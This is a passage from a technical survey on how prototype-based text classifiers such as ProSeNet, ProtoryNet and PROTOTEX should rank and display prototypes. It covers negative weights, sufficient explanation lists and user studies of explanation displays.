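A display of the four most similar prototypes would probably list P10 instead of P8. After users had shortened the displayed texts, P10 had a similarity of 0.73. Shortening changed the similarities of P2, P4 and P6 by at most 0.03, so P10 was probably closer to the input than P8 even before the shortening. Listing P10 would make the explanation look more sensible, since P8's text mentions neither food nor service, but it would hide the prototype that counted most.

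Ranking by contribution also limits how much of the class total the display can leave out. The six unlisted prototypes contribute at most 0.92 each, or about 5.5 together, so the four listed ones account for at least 61 per cent of the total. Ranking by similarity sets no such limit, because an unlisted prototype could have any class weight.

Koulogeorge and colleagues criticise PROTOTEX and proto-lm for claiming to show the most influential prototypes while ranking them only by closeness to the input. They propose a rule with two parts. The display should list the prototypes with the largest contributions to the predicted class, and no class weight should be negative. (Their formula requires weights above zero, but their implementation also allows zero.)

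### Why negative weights make a list hard to read

A negative class weight means that resemblance to a prototype lowers a class's total. In this invented example, a model with three prototypes classifies a restaurant review:

| Displayed text | Similarity score | Weight, Positive | Weight, Negative | Contribution to Positive | Contribution to Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great food | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
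| service was slow | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| staff were friendly | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.08 | −0.80 |
| Total | | | | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The model predicts Positive. "Staff were friendly" ranks last by contribution to Positive, below a complaint about slow service, but without it the totals would be 0.62 for Positive and 1.00 for Negative, and the prediction would change. It affects the prediction mainly by lowering the Negative total, which a list of contributions to Positive doesn't show.

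Ming, Qu and colleagues banned negative weights in ProSeNet six years before Koulogeorge and colleagues proposed their rule. Friedrich and colleagues also restrict the weights. Their paper gives the operation as min(*w*, 0), which would remove the positive weights, but they presumably meant max(*w*, 0), since all the weights in their example are positive.

Negative weights can be useful during training. In Chen and colleagues' image model, the starting weight of −0.5 for other classes increases the penalty when an image lies too close to another class's prototype, which helps keep the classes apart.

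Koulogeorge and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which changes the model. In the restaurant example, replacing −1.0 with zero would raise the Negative total to 1.00 and reverse the prediction. In models that end with a softmax, a builder can avoid this by subtracting each prototype's smallest class weight from all its class weights. This changes every class total by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. For "staff were friendly", the weights 0.1 and −1.0 become 1.1 and 0, and its contribution to Positive becomes 0.88, the largest in the list.

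The same arithmetic shows that banning negative weights isn't enough. Adding 3 to both weights of "service was slow" would raise its contribution to Positive to 1.92. The prototype would then top the list of reasons for a positive prediction, even though no weight was negative and the probabilities hadn't changed. With two classes, subtracting each prototype's smallest weight from both of its weights prevents this. ProSeNet's training has a similar effect because it penalises the sum of the weights, which pushes each prototype's smallest weight towards zero.

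A more general solution is to rank prototypes by how much they favour one class over another. The three prototypes above favour Positive over Negative by 0.40, −0.78 and 0.88, and shifting the weights does not change these differences. With many classes, the most useful comparison is usually between the predicted class and the runner-up.

Builders also have to check what the model multiplies by the weights. Cosine similarity can be negative, so a prototype with a positive weight can still make a negative contribution. PROTOTEX has a worse problem because it uses distances. If two prototypes have the same positive weight and lie at distances of 0.2 and 3.0, ranking them by weight times distance puts the one at 3.0 first. Readers would then see the prototype less like the input as the main reason for the prediction. Converting distances to similarities before the final layer, as ProSeNet does,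 avoids this.

### One prototype for each sentence

Hong and colleagues avoid ranking prototypes in ProtoryNet by matching each sentence to only its most similar prototype, which they call the active prototype. The model sets the sentence's similarity to every other prototype to zero before passing the similarities to the recurrent network. The display can therefore show one prototype per sentence without omitting any that the network used.

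ProtoryNet uses a sharpened softmax instead of picking the largest similarity directly, because training by gradient descent needs functions that change smoothly. It multiplies the similarities by at least a million, applies the softmax, and multiplies the results by the original similarities.

If a sentence lies at distances of 1.0 and 1.1 from two prototypes, its ProtoryNet similarities to them are 0.905 and 0.896. An ordinary softmax would weight the two almost equally, at 0.502 and 0.498. Multiplying the similarities by a million first turns the difference of 0.009 into 9,000, so the weights are effectively 1 and 0. The first prototype's similarity stays at 0.905 and the second's drops to zero.

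Using one prototype per sentence lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points on six sets of reviews, compared with using them all. That is a small loss for a much shorter explanation, but the model also loses information about sentences that contain two opinions. In one positive Yelp review, the sentence "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" matches a prototype about taking one's money somewhere with better service, which reflects the concern about price but not the judgment that it was "well worth it". Hong and colleagues give that prototype a sentiment score of 0.028 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

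A near tie also makes the display unstable, since a small change in wording could switch the active prototype. Printing the runner-up's similarity would let the reader see the near tie.

Hong and colleagues obtain the sentiment scores by running each prototype through the trained model as if it were a complete review, so the scores don't measure contributions to a prediction. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple average of these scores, accuracy on Yelp fell from 96.2 to 80.2 per cent, which shows that the order and combination of sentences matter. A builder can measure a sentence's effect by removing it and running the model again.

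ProtoryNet also shows that a model may need far fewer prototypes than it starts with. On Amazon reviews, Hong and colleagues removed the 186 of its 200 prototypes that were each active for fewer than 0.5 per cent of sentences, then retrained the later layers. Accuracy stayed at 91.8 per cent. Across the six sets of reviews, 7 to 23 prototypes were enough to preserve accuracy, and a reader could look through that many. Other designs may need more. Xie and colleagues found that proto-lm's accuracy generally rose until it had about 1,000 prototypes.

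### Showing that something is missing

Some classes, such as sentences without propaganda, have no characteristic content to show. In PROTOTEX, Das and colleagues use one "negative prototype" for this class and 19 prototypes for propaganda.

Without the negative prototype, the model could recognise an ordinary sentence only by its distance from the propaganda prototypes. Das and colleagues compared the two designs using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of propaganda sentences the model finds with the share of sentences it flags that are propaganda. The score for propaganda was 0.40 without the negative prototype and 0.64 with it, while the equivalent score for ordinary sentences rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. The model without the negative prototype also used a simpler training procedure, which may explain some of the difference.

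The negative prototype helps the classifier much more than it helps the display. A harmless sentence about a trade meeting doesn't show why a sentence about a court ruling is also harmless. No single example can show that nothing in the input resembles propaganda, because that claim covers the whole input and all 19 propaganda prototypes. Das and colleagues discuss an approach from search engine research that uses a summary of a document to show that it is off topic, but they expect such summaries to give only weak and noisy evidence for a negative class like this one.

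A fixed-length list makes the problem worse. Since only one prototype stands for ordinary sentences, a list of five must include at least four propaganda prototypes, even when the model predicts no propaganda. Das and colleagues showed users lists of this length. The model had predicted no propaganda for half of their 20 test sentences, so for those sentences most of the prototypes presented as evidence belonged to the opposite class.

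A better display would show how far the input is from the nearest propaganda prototypes. For example, it could report that the closest one has a similarity of 0.08, while sentences the model flags usually score above 0.50. The closest prototype's text would then be a useful contrast, as long as the caption states that the input does *not* resemble it.

### Lists that guarantee the prediction

Even a list ranked by contribution may not be enough to determine the prediction, because the reader doesn't know what the unlisted prototypes added to other classes. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) looked for lists that are enough. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an input's similarities to prototypes, chosen so that any other input that fits them must get the same class.

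They illustrate the problem with an invented model that distinguishes two penguin species from photographs. The display shows only the prototype with the highest similarity score.

| Prototype | Weight, emperor | Weight, royal | Score, image 1 | Score, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
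| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor total** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Royal total** | | | 115 | 115 |

Both images get the explanation "royal beak, 8", but the model classifies the first as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor. Ranking prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class would distinguish the two explanations, since the royal beak adds nothing to the emperor total. However, "royal beak, contribution 80" wouldn't guarantee a prediction of royal penguin, because the emperor total could be higher.

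Their simplest method builds a sufficient list in four steps:

1. List the prototype with the highest similarity score.
2. Work out the possible range for each unlisted prototype. Its score cannot exceed the lowest score on the list, and in this model it cannot be below zero.
3. For each rival class, assume the worst. Give unlisted prototypes that favour the rival their highest possible score, and give those that favour the predicted class their lowest.
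4. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, stop. Otherwise, add the prototype with the next highest score and return to step 2.

If the list for the first image shows only the royal beak, every other score could be as high as 8, and in the worst case the emperor class would win by 96. Adding the neck patch limits the remaining scores to 3. The royal class then wins by 14 even in the worst case, so two prototypes are enough. The neck patch counts against the prediction, but the reader needs it to know that the evidence for an emperor penguin is weak. The two classes have closer scores for the second image, and its list needs four of the five prototypes.

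In the trained models that Soria and colleagues tested, the lists were usually much longer. Ten prototypes were enough on average only for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average was 41, from a model that started with 100 prototypes. Wrong predictions needed an average of 62 prototypes, compared with 37 for correct ones, so a long list might serve as a warning that the prediction is wrong.

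Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual short explanations from these models are misleading, which is true by their strict standard. Their test considers the worst case, in which each unlisted score can vary separately, including in combinations that real images may never produce. A list can therefore fail the test and still identify the prototypes that mattered most.

A second method shortens the list by using the distances between prototypes. Suppose an input is 0.5 from prototype A, and A is 2.5 from prototype B. The input must then be at least 2.0 from B, so its similarity to B is at most 0.02 under ProSeNet's formula, and the list can leave B out. On CIFAR-10, this method cut the average list from 41 prototypes to 9, and to fewer than 7 for correct predictions. Readers would have to trust the distances, though, because the displayed texts don't show how far apart the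 prototypes are.

The second method works only with true distances, and cosine similarity isn't one. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends it to cosine similarity, using the same bounds as the earlier formula for shortened texts. The paper also covers prototypes with a spread as well as a centre, and models that apply a softmax to the similarity scores. The simpler method works with any similarity function, as long as the builder uses that function's minimum, which is −1 for cosine.

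They also developed a method for models in which most class weights are zero and none are negative. It first lists every prototype with a weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's total exactly, then adds others only as needed to limit the totals of the other classes. On photographs of pets, this took an average of 30 prototypes, compared with 99 for an older design using the simpler method. Soria and colleagues recommend sparse, non-negative weights for this reason. The choice of weights isn't the only way to get short lists, though. A cosine model needed 4.4 per cent of its prototypes on the same photographs, only slightly more than the sparse model's 4.0 per cent.

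### What carries over to text

The mathematics applies directly to text models that compare one embedding with each prototype and add up weighted similarities, such as ProSeNet and the sentence-level version of Proto-Trex. The CIFAR-10 model is the closest comparison because it also reduced each image to a single vector. ProSeNet may suit the distance method particularly well because its training penalises prototypes closer together than a threshold of 1.0 or 2.0.

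The guarantee doesn't apply to ProtoryNet, because its recurrent network does more than add up its inputs. Models that compare many phrases from each input could also need very long lists. The distance method needed an average of more than 10,000 patch-prototype pairs on bird photographs, where the model compares 49 patches of each image with its prototypes.

Both papers tested only image classifiers, so nobody knows how long the lists would be for restaurant reviews. They might be shorter, because a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only one rival class to rule out, while the bird model has 199.

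### What to print

A builder can settle the prediction without a long list by printing what the unlisted prototypes add to each class. Here is an invented display for the hotel review "nice room but the heating never worked", from a model with 100 prototypes:

| Displayed text | Similarity score | Class weight | Contribution to Negative | Contribution to Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shower was cold the whole stay | 0.60 | 2.5 (Negative) | 1.50 | 0 |
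| lovely clean room | 0.50 | 1.8 (Positive) | 0 | 0.90 |
| asked twice and nobody came | 0.30 | 2.0 (Negative) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 97 other prototypes | | | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| **Total** | | | **3.00** | **2.00** |

The reader can check the result by adding up the numbers. Negative leads by 1.00, which gives it a probability of 73 per cent. The unlisted prototypes supply 30 per cent of the Negative total and 55 per cent of the Positive total, so the list explains the Negative total better than the Positive one. The list also includes the strongest Positive prototype, which a list of reasons for Negative alone would omit.

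The similarity score and class weight should stay beside each contribution because a contribution of 1.50, for example, could come from a close match with a modest weight or from a poor match with a very large weight, as with "Oliver Rocks!". In the second case, the reader should not expect the two texts to look alike.

If the model allows negative contributions, the line for unlisted prototypes needs separate sums for positive and negative amounts. Otherwise, contributions of 3.0 and −2.9 would appear as 0.1, and the reader would think that the unlisted prototypes hardly mattered. Some final layers also add a fixed amount, called a bias, to each class's score. Das and colleagues set it to zero in PROTOTEX so that all the information would pass through the prototypes. If a model keeps the bias, the table needs another line for it.

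## One prototype shown in several ways, and what readers make of it

One prototype in ProSeNet's Yelp model begins "pizza is good but" and has a class weight of 2.09 for Negative. Ming, Qu and colleagues printed it with its shortened text and three neighbouring reviews, so we can compare what different displays would lead a reader to believe about the same vector.

### Five displays of the pizza prototype

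The whole text reads "pizza is good but i wo n't oder again extremely slow delivery not". The misspelling is the reviewer's, and "wo n't" is two tokens. Most people would say this prototype is about slow pizza delivery. They would expect it to respond to reviews about late takeaways and would be puzzled to find it in the explanation for a steakhouse review.

The shortened text keeps eight of the 13 tokens: "pizza is good but wo n't slow not". Someone who saw only these words would probably guess that the text was about a slow pizza restaurant. The shortened text drops "delivery", a word that the obvious interpretation of the whole text depends on. If the trained model follows the published formula for simplification, the encoder produced the final vector without that word.

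A keyword mask would keep the whole review and mark some of its words. This one is made up for illustration:

pizza is **good but** i **wo n't** oder again extremely **slow** delivery not

A reader would notice some praise, a change of tone, and a refusal to come back because of slowness. The mask looks much like ProSeNet's display, where capitals mark the eight kept tokens. The two need different captions, though, because the unmarked words in a whole-text prototype still affect the vector, while the lower-case words in ProSeNet's display had no effect on it.

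The three neighbours give a different impression. Two of them, the complaints about bland food and a rule on mixing dishes, appeared earlier and each have a similarity of 0.76. The third (0.71) includes "it was good but overpriced" and ends with "never again". None of them mentions pizza, delivery or waiting, so a reader would be more likely to notice the shared pattern of praise followed by "but" and a complaint. Ming, Qu and colleagues also interpret the prototype as a change of sentiment. They coloured the matching words by hand, so the colours show their interpretation, not something the model computed. These neighbours are less close than those printed for the complaint about slow service and greasy noodles, which score between 0.86 and 0.93.

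A written label depends on what its writer saw. To take two invented labels, someone who saw only the whole text might write "Slow pizza delivery", while someone who saw the neighbours might write "Praise followed by a complaint". Both would look equally authoritative on the screen. Many published labels name topics, such as "Staff responsiveness" and "Building & style" in a hotel example from Wei and colleagues. Topic labels would work badly here, because the neighbours share a structure but no topic beyond eating out. Nareti and colleagues use a language model to summarise a prototype's nearest phrases. Their method would have a better chance of finding the structure if it worked with whole reviews.

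A builder with access to the model can choose between the two labels by scoring a few invented sentences against the prototype:

| Test sentence | Expected score if the prototype is about slow delivery | Expected score if it is about praise followed by a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| the pizza took two hours to arrive | High | Low |
| lovely room but the bill was a shock | Low | High |
| the bill was a shock but lovely room | Low | Low |

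If the second and third sentences both score high, the order doesn't matter, and "Mixed review" would be a better label.

The next table compares the five displays.

| Display | What the reader sees | What stays hidden | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | One complete review | Which words matter, and that the vector may come from only eight of them | Encode the text and measure its distance from the prototype vector |
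| Shortened text | The words the encoder read | What the reviewer was complaining about | Read it beside the full review |
| Keyword mask (invented) | The full review with five tokens marked | How much the unmarked words matter, and how the marks change with the input | Delete the marked tokens, encode again, and compare with deleting five random ones |
| Three neighbours | Other reviews that the model places nearby | Which of their shared features counts | Score test sentences like those above |
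| Written label (invented) | One interpretation | The evidence for it and the exceptions | Ask someone to predict from the label which new reviews will score high |

### Matching reviews with prototypes

Ming, Qu and colleagues tested their prototypes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of 70 questions showed a review and three prototypes, and workers chose the prototype with the most similar sentiment or "None of the above". One prototype was the one the model scored as most similar to the review, and the other two were picked at random from the rest. Each question had about 12.5 valid answers on average, and the most popular answer counted as correct.

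The model's choice matched the workers' most popular answer on 61.8 per cent of the questions, compared with about 33 per cent if it had picked a prototype at random. Individual workers agreed with the most popular answer 66.7 per cent of the time. The 61.8 and 66.7 per cent figures leave out the questions on which "None of the above" won. The researchers report 13.1 per cent for that option without saying what it is a share of. It is probably close to the share of questions the option won, since nine out of 70 would be 12.9 per cent.

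The model was therefore nearly as good as a typical worker at finding the most popular answer, though the comparison is rough. Each worker's own vote helped decide the correct answer, and the researchers dropped workers who scored below 50 per cent, both of which raise the workers' figure. Some questions also had no clear answer. In the published example, the review strongly praises a steak restaurant and all three prototypes are just as positive, so a worker's disagreement with the model is little evidence of a fault in it.

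Ming, Qu and colleagues then used the answers to repair the model. For each question the model got wrong, they read the prototype it had chosen and that prototype's neighbours. If the neighbours differed in sentiment, they deleted the prototype. If the neighbours agreed but the prototype's text was misleading, they replaced the text with a neighbour's. Under this rule, the pizza prototype would probably stay but get a new text, since its neighbours agree and only its text points to delivery.

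They replaced 13 prototypes, removed five and retrained the model, whose accuracy hardly changed. In a second round with new workers, agreement with the popular answer rose to 68.2 per cent. The rise is encouraging, but it amounts to roughly four more correct answers on about 60 questions, which could easily be chance. The individual workers' figure also rose, to 69.8 per cent, so the second set of questions may have been slightly easier.

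Everyone in both rounds saw the prototypes in the same form, so the study shows that people often accept ProSeNet's matches, but it doesn't test whether another form of display would have worked better. Both the texts and the model changed between the rounds.

### Sentences against whole reviews

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people to compare ProtoryNet's sentence prototypes with ProSeNet's whole-review prototypes. Forty-two respondents called themselves non-technical, and the others had at least a master's degree and knew recurrent networks well.

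The first part used ten questions for each model, in the same format as those in the ProSeNet study. Both technical and non-technical users agreed with ProtoryNet's choices significantly more often than with ProSeNet's, and participants generally rated ProtoryNet's prototypes easier to choose between. In the last part, each participant learned how one of the two models works and then tried to identify the prototype responsible for each of three wrong predictions. Technical users did significantly better with ProtoryNet. Non-technical users did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant.

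A published question from the last part shows how uneven the comparison was. A customer complains that a garage left their car with more problems after they had spent $800, and both models wrongly predict Positive. The ProtoryNet version gives each sentence a prototype and a sentiment score, where 1 is the most positive. The first two sentences score 0.005 and 0.198, and "Unbelievable!" is matched with "but eh" at 0.683. Since the wrong prediction was Positive, a participant could find the sentence that caused the error by picking the highest score, without reading any of the prototypes.

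The ProSeNet version lists three whole reviews with their similarity scores and class weights:

| Start of displayed text | Similarity score | Class weight | Contribution, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn's automatically receive 1 for being open 24 hours | 0.732 | 0.784 (Positive) | 0.57 to Positive |
| This Starbucks is teeny-tiny! | 0.718 | 0.445 (Negative) | 0.32 to Negative |
| Exceeded my expectations! | 0.715 | 0.751 (Negative) | 0.54 to Negative |

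These three prototypes favour Negative by 0.86 to 0.57, yet the model predicted Positive. Something outside the list must have determined the prediction, and participants had no way to see what it was. The third prototype is also strange, because it counts towards Negative even though the review praises the restaurant's fried chicken.

Hong and colleagues suggest that ProtoryNet did better because its prototypes are shorter. This is plausible, since short texts are easier to compare. But the survey varied the model, the prototypes and the printed numbers along with text length, so it cannot show how much length contributed.

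### Following the model when it is wrong

Das and colleagues kept the model the same and varied what people saw beside each sentence. They collected 540 responses on 20 news sentences, half of which PROTOTEX had classified wrongly. They told participants to expect this error rate. In the first task, participants judged whether each sentence contained propaganda.

Readers who saw only the sentence were right 59 per cent of the time. Adding five random training sentences lowered this to 44 per cent. A display that always shows five prototypes, even when some are irrelevant, could lower accuracy in the same way.

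Adding the model's prediction and the examples for its top five prototypes made participants' accuracy depend on the model's. Participants were right 84 per cent of the time when the model was right and only 26 per cent when it was wrong. If the model were right half the time, they would be right about 55 per cent of the time, which is worse than with no help. By the same calculation, the display helps only when the model is right on at least 57 per cent of sentences.

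When the model was wrong, showing the examples without the prediction misled participants less, and they were right 38 per cent of the time. That is still far below 59 per cent, so the examples alone were enough to mislead people. These results are not evidence that readers learned to spot the model's mistakes.

In the second task, participants tried to predict the model's decision. They were right 50 per cent of the time with the prototype examples and 43.3 per cent with random ones. Das and colleagues conclude that the prototypes help people understand the model, but participants also gave up more often with random examples (23.3 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent with prototypes). Among those who did make a prediction, about 54 per cent were right with the prototypes and 56 per cent with random examples, so the prototypes made people more willing to answer but apparently not more accurate.

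### Predicting what the model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports a more careful test of whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior. The study collected more than 2,100 responses from 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. One of the five explanation methods was a prototype model, tested on one-sentence film reviews and a table of personal incomes. It showed users the most similar prototype, a class score and up to six important words.

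Students took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

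In both tests, any improvement should come from the explanations, because the inputs stayed the same. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong as often as right. Students therefore couldn't do well just by judging the reviews themselves.

| Prototype explanations | Change in accuracy, points | 95 per cent margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both tests | +3.68 | ±9.67 | 0.421 |
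| Forward test, reviews and incomes | −2.64 | ±9.59 | 0.566 |
| Counterfactual test, reviews and incomes | +9.53 | ±8.55 | 0.032 |

For text alone, the result is consistent with either a useful gain or a moderate loss. The counterfactual result is the best evidence that prototypes help readers, but it combines text with tabular data. It is also one of 20 comparisons in the two main results tables, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05.

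Hase and Bansal suggest that the explanations may help only when people see them beside the input. In the forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult. A builder should therefore put the prototype next to the text it explains rather than rely on users learning the model from a tutorial.

Two of their examples resemble the pizza prototype. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and students had to predict its answer after "sucks" was replaced with "bothers" and a few other words were changed. The prototype was a review saying that a film "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", with "but" and "funny" listed as important words. Here the complaint comes before the praise. Students gave five correct answers out of six after seeing either this explanation or one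 from LIME, compared with three out of six before.

The other example was a review calling a film "simple in form but rich with human events". Its prototype praised a director's handling of a sappy screenplay, and the display listed no important words. None of the methods improved on the students' earlier answers. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that marked words can help a reader see what two different texts have in common.

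Students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7, but their ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. Asking people which display they find clearest is therefore a poor substitute for testing them. The same caution applies to the ease ratings in Hong and colleagues' survey.

### A comparison that gave away the answer

Xie and colleagues come closest to comparing prototypes with highlighted words. Workers reproduced 90.0 per cent of the model's decisions on film reviews when they saw five prototypes from proto-lm, against 87.3 per cent when they saw words highlighted by LIME. On a task about whether a passage answers a question, the figures were 92.0 per cent with prototypes and 90.3 per cent with LIME.

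The two questionnaires differed in more than the form of display. The prototype version printed the sentiment of each matched review. For a review of a Korean film, all five matches were labelled "positive", so workers could answer correctly without reading any of them. Workers also had to say what the *model* had decided in the prototype version, but which sentiment the *review* expressed in the highlighting version. Given these differences, a lead of two or three points is almost no evidence of which display explains more.

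### Studies from 2026

Recent work has not filled the gap. *ProtoSSL* (2026) is the newest of these studies to have people judge prototypes, but it uses heart recordings instead of text. Final-year medical students preferred the new model's prototypes to those of a conventionally trained model, although the new model was slightly less accurate. The study compared prototypes from different models, so it offers little guidance on how to display a given prototype.

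*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations for a fake-review detector. The vast majority disliked highlighted words. Several proposed a written explanation with a few selective highlights, and participants also suggested notes on why the highlighted words mattered. These preferences are a reason to highlight fewer words and explain the highlights, but they don't show how well people understand the explanations.

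*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares three forms of highlighting: single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Pairs of spans might suit prototypes, because a display could link "good but overpriced" in the input to "good but" in the pizza review. As with any marks added afterwards, the builder would have to check that the model relies on the pairing.

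Some researchers now use language models in place of human readers because they are much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation. A language model can classify a restaurant review well by itself, so a correct answer doesn't show that the prototypes helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's two-phase approach with both people and language models as judges. This design is safer because the people's answers provide a check on the models' answers.

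None of these studies showed different readers the same text prototypes in different forms while keeping everything else the same. Das and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only which examples people saw and whether the prediction appeared. Hase and Bansal also kept the model fixed in their before-and-after comparison, but they compared one form of prototype display with none.

The missing experiment would not be difficult. For the pizza prototype and a few dozen others, a researcher could randomly assign people to one of the five displays and ask them which new reviews will score above 0.5. Reliably detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 per cent correct would require about 360 independent answers per display. The number would be higher if each person gave several answers, because those would not be fully independent.

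### Choosing a display for the task

Until someone runs that experiment, the choice has to rest on indirect evidence and on what each display leaves out.

To audit a whole model, a builder should list every prototype with its class weight, a short text and a few neighbours. ProSeNet's Yelp model has 80 prototypes with a substantial weight. Listing one text and three neighbours for each, at about 20 words apiece, takes 6,400 words, or roughly half an hour's reading. Hong and colleagues reduced a ProtoryNet model to 15 prototypes that fit on half a page, sorted by sentiment score. Sorting makes oddities easy to spot. For example, a sentence saying that the food at a pizzeria was delicious scores only 0.603, while the other favourable prototypes score at least 0.949. A model with thousands of prototypes needs written labels as an index, which is how Ley and colleagues use theirs. The builder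 should still read the examples behind any label that matters.

A lay reader who wants to understand one decision needs less material and can start with one or two prototypes that contributed heavily to it. These should appear as complete sentences beside the input, with only a few words marked. The shortened pizza text would be a bad choice because it hardly makes sense. The whole text reads better but draws attention to delivery, so the builder should add a tested label such as "Praise followed by a complaint" or project the prototype onto a more typical review. The display should also show the strongest evidence for the other class and how often the model is wrong. Participants in Das and colleagues' study accepted the model's mistakes even though they knew it was often wrong, so a warning alone may not be enough.

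To find a faulty prototype, the builder should start from a wrong prediction and rank all the prototypes by how much they favoured the wrong class over the right one. The garage review shows why a list of the three most similar prototypes is not enough. The builder should then read the neighbours of the highest-ranked prototypes, as Ming, Qu and colleagues did, and decide whether the text is misleading or the prototype mixes unrelated reviews. Removing a suspect prototype and rerunning the model shows whether it affected that prediction, and testing on held-out reviews shows which other predictions depended on it.
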